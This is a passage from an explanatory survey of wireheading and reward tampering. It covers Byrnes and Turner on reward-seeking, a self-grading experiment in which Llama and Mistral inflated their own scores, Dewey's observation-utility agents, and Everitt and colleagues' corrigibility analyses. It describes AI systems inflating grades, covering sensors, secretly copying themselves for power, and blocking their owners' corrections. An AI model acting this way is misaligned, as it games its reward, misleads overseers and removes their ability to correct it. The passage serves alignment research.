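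In 2025 Byrnes described how designers could deliberately make a system want somebody to press its reward button. They would show it the button being pressed and deliver the reward immediately afterwards, so that credit assignment attached value to the sight of the press. They could then give it a task and promise to press the button when it finished. The system would do the task to get the button pressed, much as people do boring work for money.

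This is compatible with Turner's position, as Byrnes says. Turner denies that every advanced system will inevitably want its reward button pressed, while Byrnes claims that designers can build one that does. Byrnes also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward. A hungry person, for example, wants food rather than the reward that eating causes in the brain. The distinction does little to protect the button's owner, because a system that wants the button pressed has a reason to take it, and taking it would interfere with the delivery of reward whatever the motive.

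Designers could instead hide the button. In one of Byrnes's examples, the designers sometimes pause an AI when it sends an email, score the email, and restart the AI with the reward already in place. The AI never sees a person reach for a button or frown at a screen, so credit assignment is more likely to attach value to sending good emails. Byrnes agrees that a system motivated directly to do its task would be far better than one that works for button presses, but he thinks such a system is harder to achieve than Turner supposes.

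Byrnes worries that the AI would learn to value seeming to complete the task, and would learn that getting caught misbehaving is bad rather than that misbehaving is bad. In the worst case he considers, the AI secretly sends out a copy of itself to gain money and power for whatever it wants. Such an AI would be dangerous even if it had no interest in its reward signal.

### Language models that grade themselves

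Experiments can at least show whether training exploits a reward channel that a system controls. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, under three conditions. In two of the conditions the model first answered a question and then graded its own answer, following the same instructions in both. Only the source of the reward differed between those two:

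| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Source of the reward | Average self-grade minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside evaluation | Not applicable |
| Honest | Yes | Outside evaluation | −0.02 to +0.03 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Up to 0.41 |

The models worked on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Africa and Ting used REINFORCE, which belongs to the class of methods that Turner's essay addresses. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The updates covered both the answer and the grade, so a high reward made both more likely.

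Africa and Ting also analyse the case where one action is always available and always brings the maximum reward of 1, while work on the task brings an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}<1$. They prove that the best policy is always to take that action, and that choosing the task for a single step lowers the agent's expected total reward by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, however heavily the agent discounts the future. If the task brought an expected reward of at most 0.8, the loss would be at least 0.2. The proof does not show whether training finds this policy. In the experiment it was easy to find, because a model only has to write a high number, which it will sometimes do by chance.

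In the Selfgrade condition, where a model's grade for its own work set its reward, both models inflated their grades. Llama's reward for summaries rose to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy levelled off at around 0.5. Self-grades exceeded accuracy on all three tasks, and the gap was two to three times as large for summaries as for arithmetic. Africa and Ting attribute this difference to greater ambiguity about what counts as a good summary. In the Control and Honest conditions, reward followed accuracy throughout. Since the Honest models also graded themselves, the inflation came from control over the reward and not from self-grading alone.

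The online summary *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reports that Mistral learned to do the arithmetic and inflated its grades at the same time. A reader noticed that Llama's arithmetic accuracy seemed to rise near the end of training and asked what would happen in a longer run. The reply was that the rise lay within wide error bands and that longer training would be worth trying. The summary also warns that a model with a better understanding of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even when the grades have no effect on its reward.

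Llama inflated its grades earlier and more strongly than Mistral, which Africa and Ting read as support for the prediction that larger models wirehead more. The models are too close in size to support this, at 8 billion parameters for Llama and 7 billion for Mistral, and they come from different developers. Africa and Ting acknowledge that frontier models might resist grade inflation or exploit it more subtly.

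The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce wireheading behaviour when a model controls its own reward. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model aims at reward. REINFORCE makes a model more likely to give itself a top grade whenever doing so brings a high reward, so Turner's account predicts the same grade inflation in a model with no concept of reward. The models also never had to choose between reward and the task, because a model in the Selfgrade condition could write an excellent summary and give it full marks without losing any reward. Its accuracy stalled because the quality of the summary affected the reward only through the model's own grade.

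Experimenters could test whether a trained model aims at reward or has a habit of writing 10 by telling it that, from now on, a grade of 3 will bring the maximum reward and a grade of 10 will bring none. A model that aimed at reward and understood the announcement would switch to 3 at once, while a model with the habit would keep writing 10 until further training changed the habit.

### Evidence from larger models

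Critics of Turner's essay cite reward hacking by large language models such as Claude as evidence that these models do aim at reward. Turner has replied that most of the observed cases are what he calls specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution to its task. For example, a model might write the expected answers to software tests directly into its code instead of solving the problem. It need not care about the reward that its training program computes from the tests.

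Of the tests Turner discusses, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* comes closest to testing the stronger claim. Researchers tried to lead Claude step by step towards modifying its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for his view. The result suggests that these models had no strong drive to tamper with their reward function, but the experiment did not measure whether they chose other actions for the sake of reward.

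A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether it aims at reward, either. Turner points out that a sentence such as "To get higher reward, I should do X" can have several explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating the way people write about AI. It may also be aiming at reward, either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning. He had thought that a goal of seeking reward would have to form early in training, before a system knew what reward was. But language models already learn the concept from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training could then strengthen thoughts that involve it. They may also have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward,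 and may apply it to themselves.

He has stated what would prove him wrong. Given a clear choice between a higher reward signal and a completed task, where it could not have both, a system would have to prefer the signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by tampering with stored values or deceiving whoever assigns the reward. The preference must come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that encourage it. Africa and Ting's models do not meet this standard, because the experiment never offered them that choice. A second, stricter prediction also requires evidence that the stereotype is not responsible, such as the same result in a model trained on no text about AI.

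## Dewey's observation-utility maximiser

*Learning What to Value* describes Dewey's observation-utility maximiser, an agent whose designers write its goal as a utility function $U$, which the agent uses to score predicted histories. Turner's tests are meant to find out what goal a trained network pursues, since nobody wrote one into it.

### The rule

Dewey's rule differs from Hutter's reward-maximising rule in one term. Where Hutter's has the sum of future rewards, $(r_k+\dots+r_m)$, Dewey's has $U(h_m)$:

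$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\;U(h_m)\;P(o_k r_k\ldots o_m r_m\mid h_{k-1},\,a_k\ldots a_m)$$

The two agents can have the same world model and search the same futures. Dewey's agent may still receive a number from the register in each cycle, but the number is only another entry in the history, and $U$ can be defined so that it counts as evidence or has no effect.

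The bracketed term in the reward rule starts at the present cycle, whereas $U$ takes the history from the first cycle onwards. The past matters because it affects what later observations mean. If the cleaning robot taped a photograph over its lens in cycle 3, a picture of a bare floor in cycle 9 gives almost no information about the floor.

The rule places almost no restriction on $U$. If $U$ adds up the reward entries, the agent is a reward maximiser again and will seize the register. If $U$ assigns 1 to histories in which every action matches the output of a chosen program, and 0 to all others, the agent imitates that program. Protection against wireheading therefore depends on the choice of $U$ as well as the rule.

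Some utility functions leave the agent without a best policy when the future has no last cycle. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that can collect a single payment in any cycle $t$ and gets $1-1/t$. The payment is 0.9 in cycle 10 and 0.99 in cycle 100, so waiting one more cycle is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They prove that a best policy exists if $U$ is continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future can change a history's value only slightly. An agent that plans up to a fixed cycle $m$, with finitely many actions and observations, always has a best plan.

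The utility function must also assign values to histories that end early. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, which researchers often interpret as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. One way to do this is to give an unfinished history the value of its worst continuation. Suppose the robot plans for ten cycles, $U$ adds 1 for each clean cycle and subtracts 1 for each dirty one, and a program stops producing output after three clean cycles. A designer who interprets this as death might assign a value of 3. In the worst continuation, the remaining seven cycles are all dirty, so the value is $3 - 7 = -4$. If dirty cycles counted for 0, both interpretations would give 3.

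### What the function has to do

Dewey's framework draws on the work of Nick Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, a talk that starts from what the designers want and treats reward as a special case. What they want is for some part of the world, which Hay calls the effect $e$, to turn out a certain way. The effect might be the temperature of a room over time, or the state of the whole universe for the next $T$ years. A function $u(e)$ gives the value of each effect. The agent never receives $e$ itself, so it has to infer the effect from its history:

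$$U(h_m)=\sum_{e}u(e)\,P(e\mid h_m)$$

The value of a history is therefore the average value of the outcomes it might indicate, weighted by each outcome's probability given the history.

Hay illustrates the weighting with a robot that looks for pets. Finding a turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0 and a spider $-10$. One action finds a turtle with probability 0.6 and a spider with probability 0.4, for an expected value of 2. Another finds a cat with probability 0.8, nothing with probability 0.15 and a spider with probability 0.05, for an expected value of 3.5. The robot chooses the second action, although a turtle is worth more than a cat.

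The inference from history to outcome must allow for unreliable sensors. Hay's version for an environment with a hidden state $s$ uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It combines the probability of $s$ given the agent's actions with the probability that $s$ would produce the observations:

$$P(s\mid h_m)=\frac{P(\text{observations}\mid s)\,P(s\mid \text{actions})}{\sum_{s'}P(\text{observations}\mid s')\,P(s'\mid \text{actions})}$$

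Suppose the cleaning robot sweeps the floor, which leaves it clean with probability 0.8, and the camera then shows a bare floor. The camera does this 95% of the time when the floor is clean and 10% of the time when it is dirty, so the probability that the floor is clean rises to $0.76/(0.76+0.02)$, or about 0.97. Now suppose the robot instead tapes a photograph of a bare floor over the lens and sweeps nothing, and the floor is clean with probability 0.05. The camera will show a bare floor whether or not the floor is clean, so the picture leaves the probability at 0.05. Both histories end with the same picture, but $U$ assigns a much lower value to the second because that history also includes the taping.

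An observation-utility maximiser's utility function takes observations as input, and the agent uses them as evidence, much as a doctor examines an X-ray to find out about a bone. The name can mislead, because it does not mean that the agent values pleasant observations.

Hay doubted that people could write such a function in full and suggested agents that learn it, as Dewey's value learners do.

### Three shortcuts

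Dewey considers three ways the agent might seem able to cheat: rewriting its utility function, falsifying its memories and tampering with its sensors. He argues that it would have no reason to do any of them, but his arguments rest on different premises.

A robot that can edit its own files could replace $U$ with a function that gives every history the highest possible score. Dewey replies that the agent evaluates this plan with its current function. With the new function, the robot would have no reason to clean, so the floor would stay dirty, and the current $U$ gives that future a low score. This reply assumes that the agent can predict how the edit would change its behaviour. The formula does not guarantee this, because each later $\max$ represents a choice that still maximises $U$. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016)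 formally analyses whether agents would want to change themselves in this way. In an online discussion of a draft, Dewey also acknowledged an exception, since a utility function might directly value futures in which the agent alters itself.

The history is also a file, and the robot could edit it to show ten cycles of spotless floors. Dewey gives the same answer here. The predicted future includes the edit and the dirty floor, and a robot that later believed the false record would stop sweeping too early. This answer depends on applying $U$ to the history the agent predicts will happen, not to the record it predicts it will hold. A programmer could easily confuse the two. If the planning program predicted the contents of the history file at cycle $m$ and scored those contents, a forged file would get the maximum score.

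Tampering with a sensor is different, because the false pictures do arrive and become part of the true history. Dewey replies that the history will also contain evidence of the tampering, and that a properly designed $U$ will then treat the sensor as unreliable. The robot's own actions are always in its history, so some trace will exist. But $U$ has to recognise a certain sequence of arm movements as covering the lens, and the planning rule cannot ensure that it does. Designing a function that remains accurate when sensors are deceived is a separate problem, which Hibbard takes up in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

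Everitt and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two kinds of reward tampering. Tampering with the reward function includes changing its source code, its output or the feedback that trains it. Tampering with its input means corrupting the information it receives about the world. They cite Dewey's paper as one source of current-RF (reward function) optimisation, a method against the first kind. An agent using this method scores futures with its present reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function, even if it can. The method is not enough to rule out covering the camera, which changes the function's input but not the function itself.

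### The cleaning robot under both rules

A constructed example shows how much work the rule does and how much depends on $U$. Two cleaning robots have the same body and the same world model, and each plans for ten cycles. One maximises the sum of the numbers in its register. The other follows Dewey's rule with a function that estimates, from the whole history, in how many cycles the floor was clean. Each robot compares four plans:

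- clean for all ten cycles;
- overwrite the register so that it always holds 1;
- run a script that replaces both the scoring program and $U$ with programs that always return their maximum value;
- tape a photograph of a clean floor over the camera.

The figures assume the following. In each cycle of normal cleaning, the floor is clean with probability 0.8, and the scoring program writes 1 if the picture shows a clean floor and 0 otherwise. An attempt to tamper takes up the first cycle, which adds nothing to the total, and succeeds with probability 0.9. The robot cleans normally in the other nine cycles, with two exceptions. If the script has worked, neither robot has a reason to clean, and the floor is clean in each cycle with probability 0.1. If the photograph is in place, the robot cleans without seeing the floor, and the probability is 0.5. The probability estimates used in $U$ match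 these values.

The last column adds a badly designed alternative, in which $U$ simply counts pictures of a clean floor.

| Plan | Reward rule | Dewey's rule, $U$ estimates clean cycles | Dewey's rule, $U$ counts clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean throughout | 8 | **8** | 8 |
| Overwrite the register | **8.82** | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Replace both programs | **8.82** | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Cover the camera | **8.82** | 4.77 | **8.82** |

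For the reward maximiser, each kind of tampering is worth $0.9\cdot 9+0.1\cdot 7.2=8.82$, because success fills the register with ones and failure leaves nine cycles of ordinary cleaning. It prefers tampering when the chance of success is above about 44%. For the robot that estimates clean cycles, none of the three kinds is worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed. If the script were certain to work, its value to that robot would fall from 1.53 to 0.9.

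The robot that counts clean pictures also leaves $U$ and the register alone, because Dewey's rule removes its reason to tamper with the evaluation. It still covers its camera, since its poorly chosen $U$ makes tampering with the input worthwhile.

Dewey's robot loses only 0.8 in utility by overwriting the register, the value of the cycle of cleaning it misses. Its utility function doesn't penalise the overwriting itself. If its owners scrapped any robot whose register showed a low number, it might overwrite the register in order to keep cleaning. Under this rule, a high reward has no value in itself, but the number can still matter because of how people respond to it.

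### Using the function and mentioning it

Demski and Garrabrant explain the change with a box that issues rewards. Designers could build the box into the agent as an intelligent subagent that works out what rewards humans would want to give and punishes any attempt to modify it. An agent told to get a high output from the box would still have an incentive to take control of it. If the agent instead runs the expected outcomes of its plans through the box, the box gives the plan to hack it a low score. Demski and Garrabrant write that designers can try many defences against wireheading and find the agent working against each one, but that with observation-utility agents "the problem vanishes".

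They suggest that this may be a case of the use-mention distinction from the philosophy of language. In "the floor is dirty", the speaker uses the word "floor" to talk about a floor. In "'floor' has five letters", the speaker mentions the word itself. A reward maximiser's goal mentions its evaluator. The goal is a high output from whatever is in the box, so replacing the contents is a way to achieve it. Dewey's agent uses the evaluator to compare futures. Its goal does not refer to the box, so changing the contents brings the agent no closer to achieving it.

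When a draft of Dewey's paper circulated in 2011, Hibbard objected that the two agents were not really different. Any observation-utility maximiser can be rewritten as a reward maximiser by defining the last reward as $r_m=U(h_m)$ and every earlier reward as 0. The rewritten agent takes the same actions, so the argument about seizing rewards should apply to it too. Dewey replied that a reward comes from the environment as part of an observation, and a designer cannot turn it into something else by redefining it.

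Hibbard's algebra is correct, but Dewey's reply points out that it leaves out the possibility of tampering. If a device in the world computed $U(h_m)$ and sent the agent the result in cycle $m$, the agent could interfere with the device and receive a higher number. In Hibbard's version the equation fixes the number, so the agent can change it only by changing the history. An agent defined this way would avoid tampering exactly as Dewey's does. The disagreement is partly about the word "reward", and Demski and Garrabrant note that other researchers count observation-utility agents as a kind of reinforcement learner.

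Another critic of the draft argued that any real machine must contain an evaluator, the hardware that calculates expected value, and a planner that picks actions to maximise the result, so the incentive to interfere with the calculation would return. This is true of a machine whose planner learns to predict and raise the evaluator's future outputs, but not of one whose planner submits each imagined future to the current evaluator and compares the results. Both machines could contain the same two components, so to tell them apart an engineer would have to check how the planner uses the evaluator's output.

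The claim that the problem vanishes is therefore right about rewriting $U$, on the premises above, but too strong for wireheading as a whole. Demski and Garrabrant themselves say that the problem of specifying $U$ remains, and they doubt that the use/mention analysis shows how to solve the related problem of pointing an agent at human values it doesn't yet know.

### Temperature and perceived temperature

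Tim Tyler, who commented on the draft in 2011, doubted that expected-utility maximisation could solve the wireheading problem by itself. He asked how a designer would tell a system to maximise temperature rather than "some kind of proxy or perception of temperature".

Hay's example of a thermostat shows where this question bites. The thermostat turns a heater on or off and receives a temperature reading $x_i$ in each cycle. With a target temperature $\gamma$ and true room temperatures $t_i$, its utility is

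$$u(t_1\ldots t_N)=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}(t_i-\gamma)^2$$

This formula uses the room's temperature, not the sensor's reading. To apply it, the thermostat must infer the temperature $t_i$ from the history, and Hay assumes for simplicity that the reading $x_i$ is perfect, so that $t_i=x_i$. Suppose the target is 20 degrees, the room is at 15, and a lamp beside the sensor warms the sensor to 20. The true utility is $-25$ per cycle, but the thermostat calculates 0. A more capable thermostat with the same assumption could raise its calculated utility to 0 by moving the lamp there itself.

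Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, makes the stronger claim that a utility function over actions and observations doesn't really solve the problem, because it depends only on what the agent can see. Mennen argues that an agent with such a function would hack its input to observe good things. This is true of the thermostat that relies on its reading and of the robot that counts clean pictures. It does not hold for every function of the history, since a function can give a low value to any history in which the agent moved the lamp. These functions are instead limited because they always give the same score to two worlds that produce the same history, however different the worlds are outside the agent's view.

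The harder part is getting the inference right. Hay points out that an agent's predictions of its next input are tested in every cycle, so the agent can learn from its errors. Its inference from the history to the state of the world generally can't be tested this way, because the agent has no direct access to that state. If the thermostat's inference doesn't account for lamps, no reading will correct it. Reward maximisers avoid this difficulty only because the quantity they maximise is part of their input.

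Planning makes an uncorrected error worse. Suppose the world model that predicts readings accounts for a lamp warming the sensor, but the inference inside $U$ does not. The planner will find that moving the lamp produces readings of 20, which $U$ scores highly, so it will choose the lamp over the heater whenever the lamp is easier to use. A commenter on *universal agents and utility functions*, an online post that also replaces rewards with a function of the whole history, warned of a superintelligent agent that widens the gap between the designers' best efforts and the best possible ones. Using one world model for both prediction and inference would remove this particular mismatch, because the agent would also use what it learned about the lamp when evaluating the room.

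## When the agent can change its own utility function

Dewey's argument that an agent would not rewrite its utility function works only if the agent foresees how the rewrite would change its behaviour. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues analysed agents with and without this foresight.

In their model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other picks the utility function, or the whole policy, that the agent will use in the next cycle. The agent can install any function at any time. This deliberately exaggerates what real machines can do, so that a design that is safe in the model should also be safe when the agent has less freedom. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a program that learns by a fixed method follows a single policy throughout, even though its behaviour changes.

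### Three ways to score a modification

Let $u_k$ be the utility function that the agent holds in cycle $k$. It gives each history a score from 0 to 1. The agent adds up the scores of all future cycles, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later scores count for less. Everitt and colleagues compare three agents that differ in what they add up:

$$
\begin{aligned}
V_{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-k}\,u_{i+1}(h_i)\Big]\\
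V_{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-k}\,u_{k}(h_i)\Big]\\
V_{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\textstyle\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,i-k}\,u_{k}(h_i)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ averages over futures in which the agent's current policy chooses every later action, even after the agent modifies itself. In $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$, each action comes from the policy the agent will actually have at that time. The hedonistic agent scores each part of the future with the utility function it will have at that point. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function, but only the realistic agent accounts for how a new function would change its behaviour.

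Suppose the cleaning robot can run a script in the background that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Its current function returns 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. As before, the floor is clean with probability 0.8 if the robot cleans normally and 0.1 if it has no reason to clean. With $\gamma=0.9$, a score of 1 in every cycle gives a discounted total of 10.

| Agent | Keep the function | Replace it |
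|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | **10** |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | **8** | 1.7 |

The realistic robot counts 0.8 for the present cycle, in which it still cleans, and 0.9 for all later cycles together.

### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that installing a utility function that always returns 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent by its own standard. They describe an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it install this function by typing a command. After that, its moves no longer matter to it. It might become a survival agent, concerned only with preventing anyone from restoring the old function, or it might not care whether people switch it off. The paper doesn't determine when each would happen.

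Everitt and colleagues prove that, for the ignorant agent, a modification never affects the value of a plan. Such an agent has no motive either to change itself or to avoid doing so, and may therefore change itself by accident. The authors count it as self-modification when a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Agents built on AIXI's separation of agent and environment are typically ignorant in this sense.

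The realistic agent is the safe one because, if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its initial utility function. The proof goes one cycle at a time. Suppose the robot considers a new policy that works as well as the present one, except that the robot would stop cleaning when the camera shows a cat. The model assumes that the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected value and the robot will not choose it. The same reasoning applies in the next cycle. A real machine that only estimates these values could miss such a small difference.

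Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent would not modify its utility function, but he required that the agent make a modification only if it was a strict improvement. Without that requirement, the ignorant robot in the table could either modify its utility function or keep it. The 2016 theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the robot's code run faster, and it does not require the utility function to penalise self-modification as such.

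Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless "if and only if" the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. The "only if" means that the other two agents have optimal policies that can perform arbitrarily badly, though an ignorant agent could still do well by luck. Everitt and colleagues also call the realistic agent's good performance nearly tautological, since its value function is defined as the expected score under the initial utility function.

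The theorem depends on several further assumptions:

- The agent knows what each modification would do. Everitt and colleagues name learning about these effects as the next step for the theory.
- Only the agent changes its utility function. Nobody else does.
- Neither the agent's predictions nor its utility function depend on which modifications it has made, except through its later actions.

The last assumption fails if other people can read the agent's code. A neighbour might lend the robot a better brush only if the robot's utility function gives weight to returning it. The robot would have a good reason to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues note in their later work on reward tampering that such changes can be essential to making good contracts.

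Nor does the theorem stop a realistic chess agent from altering the chessboard program so that the program reports wins.

### The simpleton's bargain

In *universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch replaced AIXI's rewards with a utility function over the whole history and asked what the agent would do if that function could change. Her test case was Orseau and Ring's Simpleton Gambit, which offers the agent maximum utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action.

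Heinisch considered three agents. Agent 1 scores the future with its current function and acts as if it will always keep that function. She rejected it as dynamically inconsistent, because it prepares for opportunities it predictably won't take. Agent 3 scores everything with the function it will hold at the end, so it accepts the bargain whenever it can. That left Agent 2, which scores each cycle with the function it holds in that cycle, and she invited readers to find its flaws.

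Agent 2 accepts the bargain if the later gain exceeds the immediate loss. If the cleaning robot were built this way, it might have to give up one cycle of cleaning worth 0.8 to get 1 instead of 0.8 in each of $n$ later cycles. Ignoring discounting, it would accept when $0.2n>0.8$, which means when there are more than four later cycles. Heinisch compared this with people who choose bliss over the power to achieve more. But if the robot accepted, its owners would get a dirty floor, and another reader objected that Agent 2 would steer towards any utility function that was easy to satisfy.

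Mennen replied with a fourth agent, which scores the future with its current utility function but predicts its later choices with the functions it will hold when it makes them. It therefore refuses the bargain, as the realistic agent would. Mennen compared it to a set of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game with one another. Heinisch helped correct his formula and liked the result, although she no longer considered it really AIXI.

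A two-step game from the same discussion shows what this foresight is worth. An agent chooses A or B twice, and its utility function changes between the choices:

| Choices | Utility before the change | Utility after the change |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

An agent that ignores the change starts with A, expecting 10. It then chooses B because its new function prefers B, and ends with −1 by its original function. Mennen's agent foresees this, so it starts with B and then chooses B again, which gives it 1 by its original function. It can't get 10, which requires choosing A twice, because its later self will choose B whatever it chose first.

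Mennen also proposed a separate variant of AIXI, which applies the utility function to the program $q$ that runs the world and to the agent's actions. The quantity to maximise becomes

$$\sum_{q}U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where the sum covers the programs that fit the history. Heinisch answered that her version could express the same preferences, since a designer can define $U(h_m)$ as an average over those programs. Someone would still have to specify which worlds contain delusion boxes. The variant changes only what $U$ evaluates, so by itself it does not give the agent the foresight of Mennen's fourth agent.

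### Optimising the current reward function

Reinforcement learners can use the same idea. Everitt and colleagues describe the reward in cycle $i$ as $R(S_i;\Theta_i)$, where $S_i$ is the state of the world and $\Theta_i$ stands for the settings of the reward function, which the agent may be able to alter. An ordinary model-based agent and a current-RF agent, which optimises its current reward function, then differ in one subscript:

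$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{i=k}^{m}R(S_i;\Theta_i)\qquad\qquad\text{current-RF: }\sum_{i=k}^{m}R(S_i;\Theta_k)$$

The agent cannot affect $\Theta_k$, because those settings were already in place when it chose its action. Everitt and colleagues trace the solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

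The running example is a grid in which an agent moves rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Each diamond there earns 1 and each rock earns −1, but stepping on certain squares reverses these signs. One diamond and one rock together earn 0 at first, and 2 if the agent has reversed the sign for rocks. An ordinary agent therefore has a reason to reverse it, but a current-RF agent still values the pair at 0.

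*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) reports an experiment in a similar grid, where the agent could change the rule by pushing a word. The grid had more rocks than diamonds, so the ordinary agent soon learned to make rocks valuable. It collected more reward but did much worse at its task of collecting diamonds. The current-RF agent did not tamper with the rule.

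That agent had two trained components, one that predicted the number of rocks in the goal area and one that predicted the number of diamonds. The current rule determined which number the agent tried to increase. The designers had therefore given the agent both the things the rule could refer to and a way to interpret the rule. The experiment shows that the method works when an agent has this information, but not how to provide it in a more complex environment.

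Current-RF optimisation needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access, meaning that the agent can find out how its reward function would score a state without reaching it. A learned prediction of rewards is not a safe substitute. If an agent steps on the sign-reversing squares by accident a few times, an accurate predictor will learn to predict more reward for doing so, and the agent will start doing it deliberately.

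### Foreseeing a change or ignoring it

A current-RF agent can still be time-inconsistent. If its reward function favours both rocks and diamonds now but only diamonds later, it may fill the goal area with rocks and then have to clear them out. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) studies a related problem, in which an agent changes how it weighs near and distant rewards as it ages. It shows that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its weighting will change.

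Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle changes to the reward function. A time-inconsistency-aware (TI-aware) agent works backwards from the last cycle, predicting what its later selves will do given the reward functions they will have. A TI-unaware agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present reward function. These closely match the realistic and ignorant agents, respectively, in the 2016 paper. That paper treated ignorance as a defect, but the later one also offers it as a solution, because people sometimes need to change an agent's goal.

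Suppose the cleaning robot's utility function has a flaw. It gives a point for each cycle in which no crumbs are visible, so the robot sweeps them under a rug and earns 0.95 per cycle. The owners want to install a corrected function at the end of the first cycle. Under that function the robot would use the dustbin, which is slower and would earn only 0.8 per cycle by the old standard. The robot can block the correction by spending the first cycle disconnecting its receiver, but it then earns nothing in that cycle. For a ten-cycle plan, the two robots calculate:

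| Robot | Accept the correction | Block it |
|---|---|---|
| TI-aware | 0.95 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.15 | **9 × 0.95 = 8.55** |
| TI-unaware | **10 × 0.95 = 9.5** | 9 × 0.95 = 8.55 |

The TI-aware robot blocks the correction for the same reason that it would refuse to replace its function with one that always returns 1. In both cases, its later self would do less of what its current function rewards. The robot cannot count the flaw as a reason to accept the correction, because it judges only by its current function, which ignores crumbs under rugs. A longer plan strengthens the incentive to block. Over 100 cycles, blocking would be worthwhile even if the correction lowered the robot's score under the old function by only 0.01 per cycle.

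The TI-unaware robot lets the owners make the change because it wrongly expects to go on sweeping crumbs under the rug. It also fails to avoid accidental changes. If the shortest route to a dirty corner runs past a magnet that would scramble its utility function and make it scatter crumbs, it will take that route, whereas the TI-aware robot would go round. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with the sign-reversing squares, which a TI-unaware agent crosses whenever they lie on its shortest path.

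They call an agent weakly corrigible if it has no incentive to stop its user from updating its objective. TI-unaware agents meet this standard. Strong corrigibility also requires an agent to maintain the user's ability to make corrections, and to avoid hard-to-reverse changes that the user may later object to. TI-unaware agents can fail both requirements. If the robot's receiver broke, the robot would have no incentive to repair it.

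Everitt and colleagues also imagine an agent that can start an unstoppable process for making diamonds. The agent knows that its user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function once it has made that many. A TI-unaware agent starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. It is willing to accept the correction later, but by then it can't stop the process.

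*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) reaches a similar position by giving the agent a compensation $C$ when its reward function changes from $R$ to $R'$, to make up for the difference in expected value. For the robot, nine more cycles under the flawed function are worth 8.55. If nine cycles of honest cleaning are worth 7.2 under the corrected function, the compensation is 1.35. According to a theorem in the paper, such an agent acts optimally for $R$ until the change and for $R'$ afterwards. Once the agent has received $C$, it no longer affects the agent's choices. Before the change, though, the agent still plans by the old function, so it would have no more reason than the TI-unaware robot to repair the receiver.

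Designers could try to protect a TI-unaware robot from accidents by making its reward function penalise driving past magnets. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether designers can reliably specify such penalties for complex environments. Designers can also make an agent aware of changes to only some of its components, for example by letting it protect its beliefs but not its reward function.

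Unawareness may also be hard to preserve in an agent that learns, because the TI-aware view is the accurate one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that SARSA, which learns from the actions an agent goes on to take, may naturally produce awareness, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at the next step, may not.

An agent could resist accidents and sabotage while still accepting correction if it could recognise which changes came from its user. Everitt and colleagues say that, in general, self-preservation and corrigibility can be combined only if the agent can do this. Its goal would also have to give it a reason to treat its user's updates differently from forged ones.

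## Deceived sensors and utility over a world model

An agent can leave its utility function untouched and still defeat the function's purpose by supplying it with false observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent does this. Its utility function is fixed and involves no reward, so the agent gains nothing by seizing a register or rewriting the function. But the function depends only on observations:

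$$u(h_k)=g(o_1,\ldots,o_k)$$

The delusion box therefore lets the agent satisfy its goal with observations it produces itself. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's safeguards would not prevent this. Those safeguards apply only to rewrites of the machine's code, and the machine can use the box without rewriting any.

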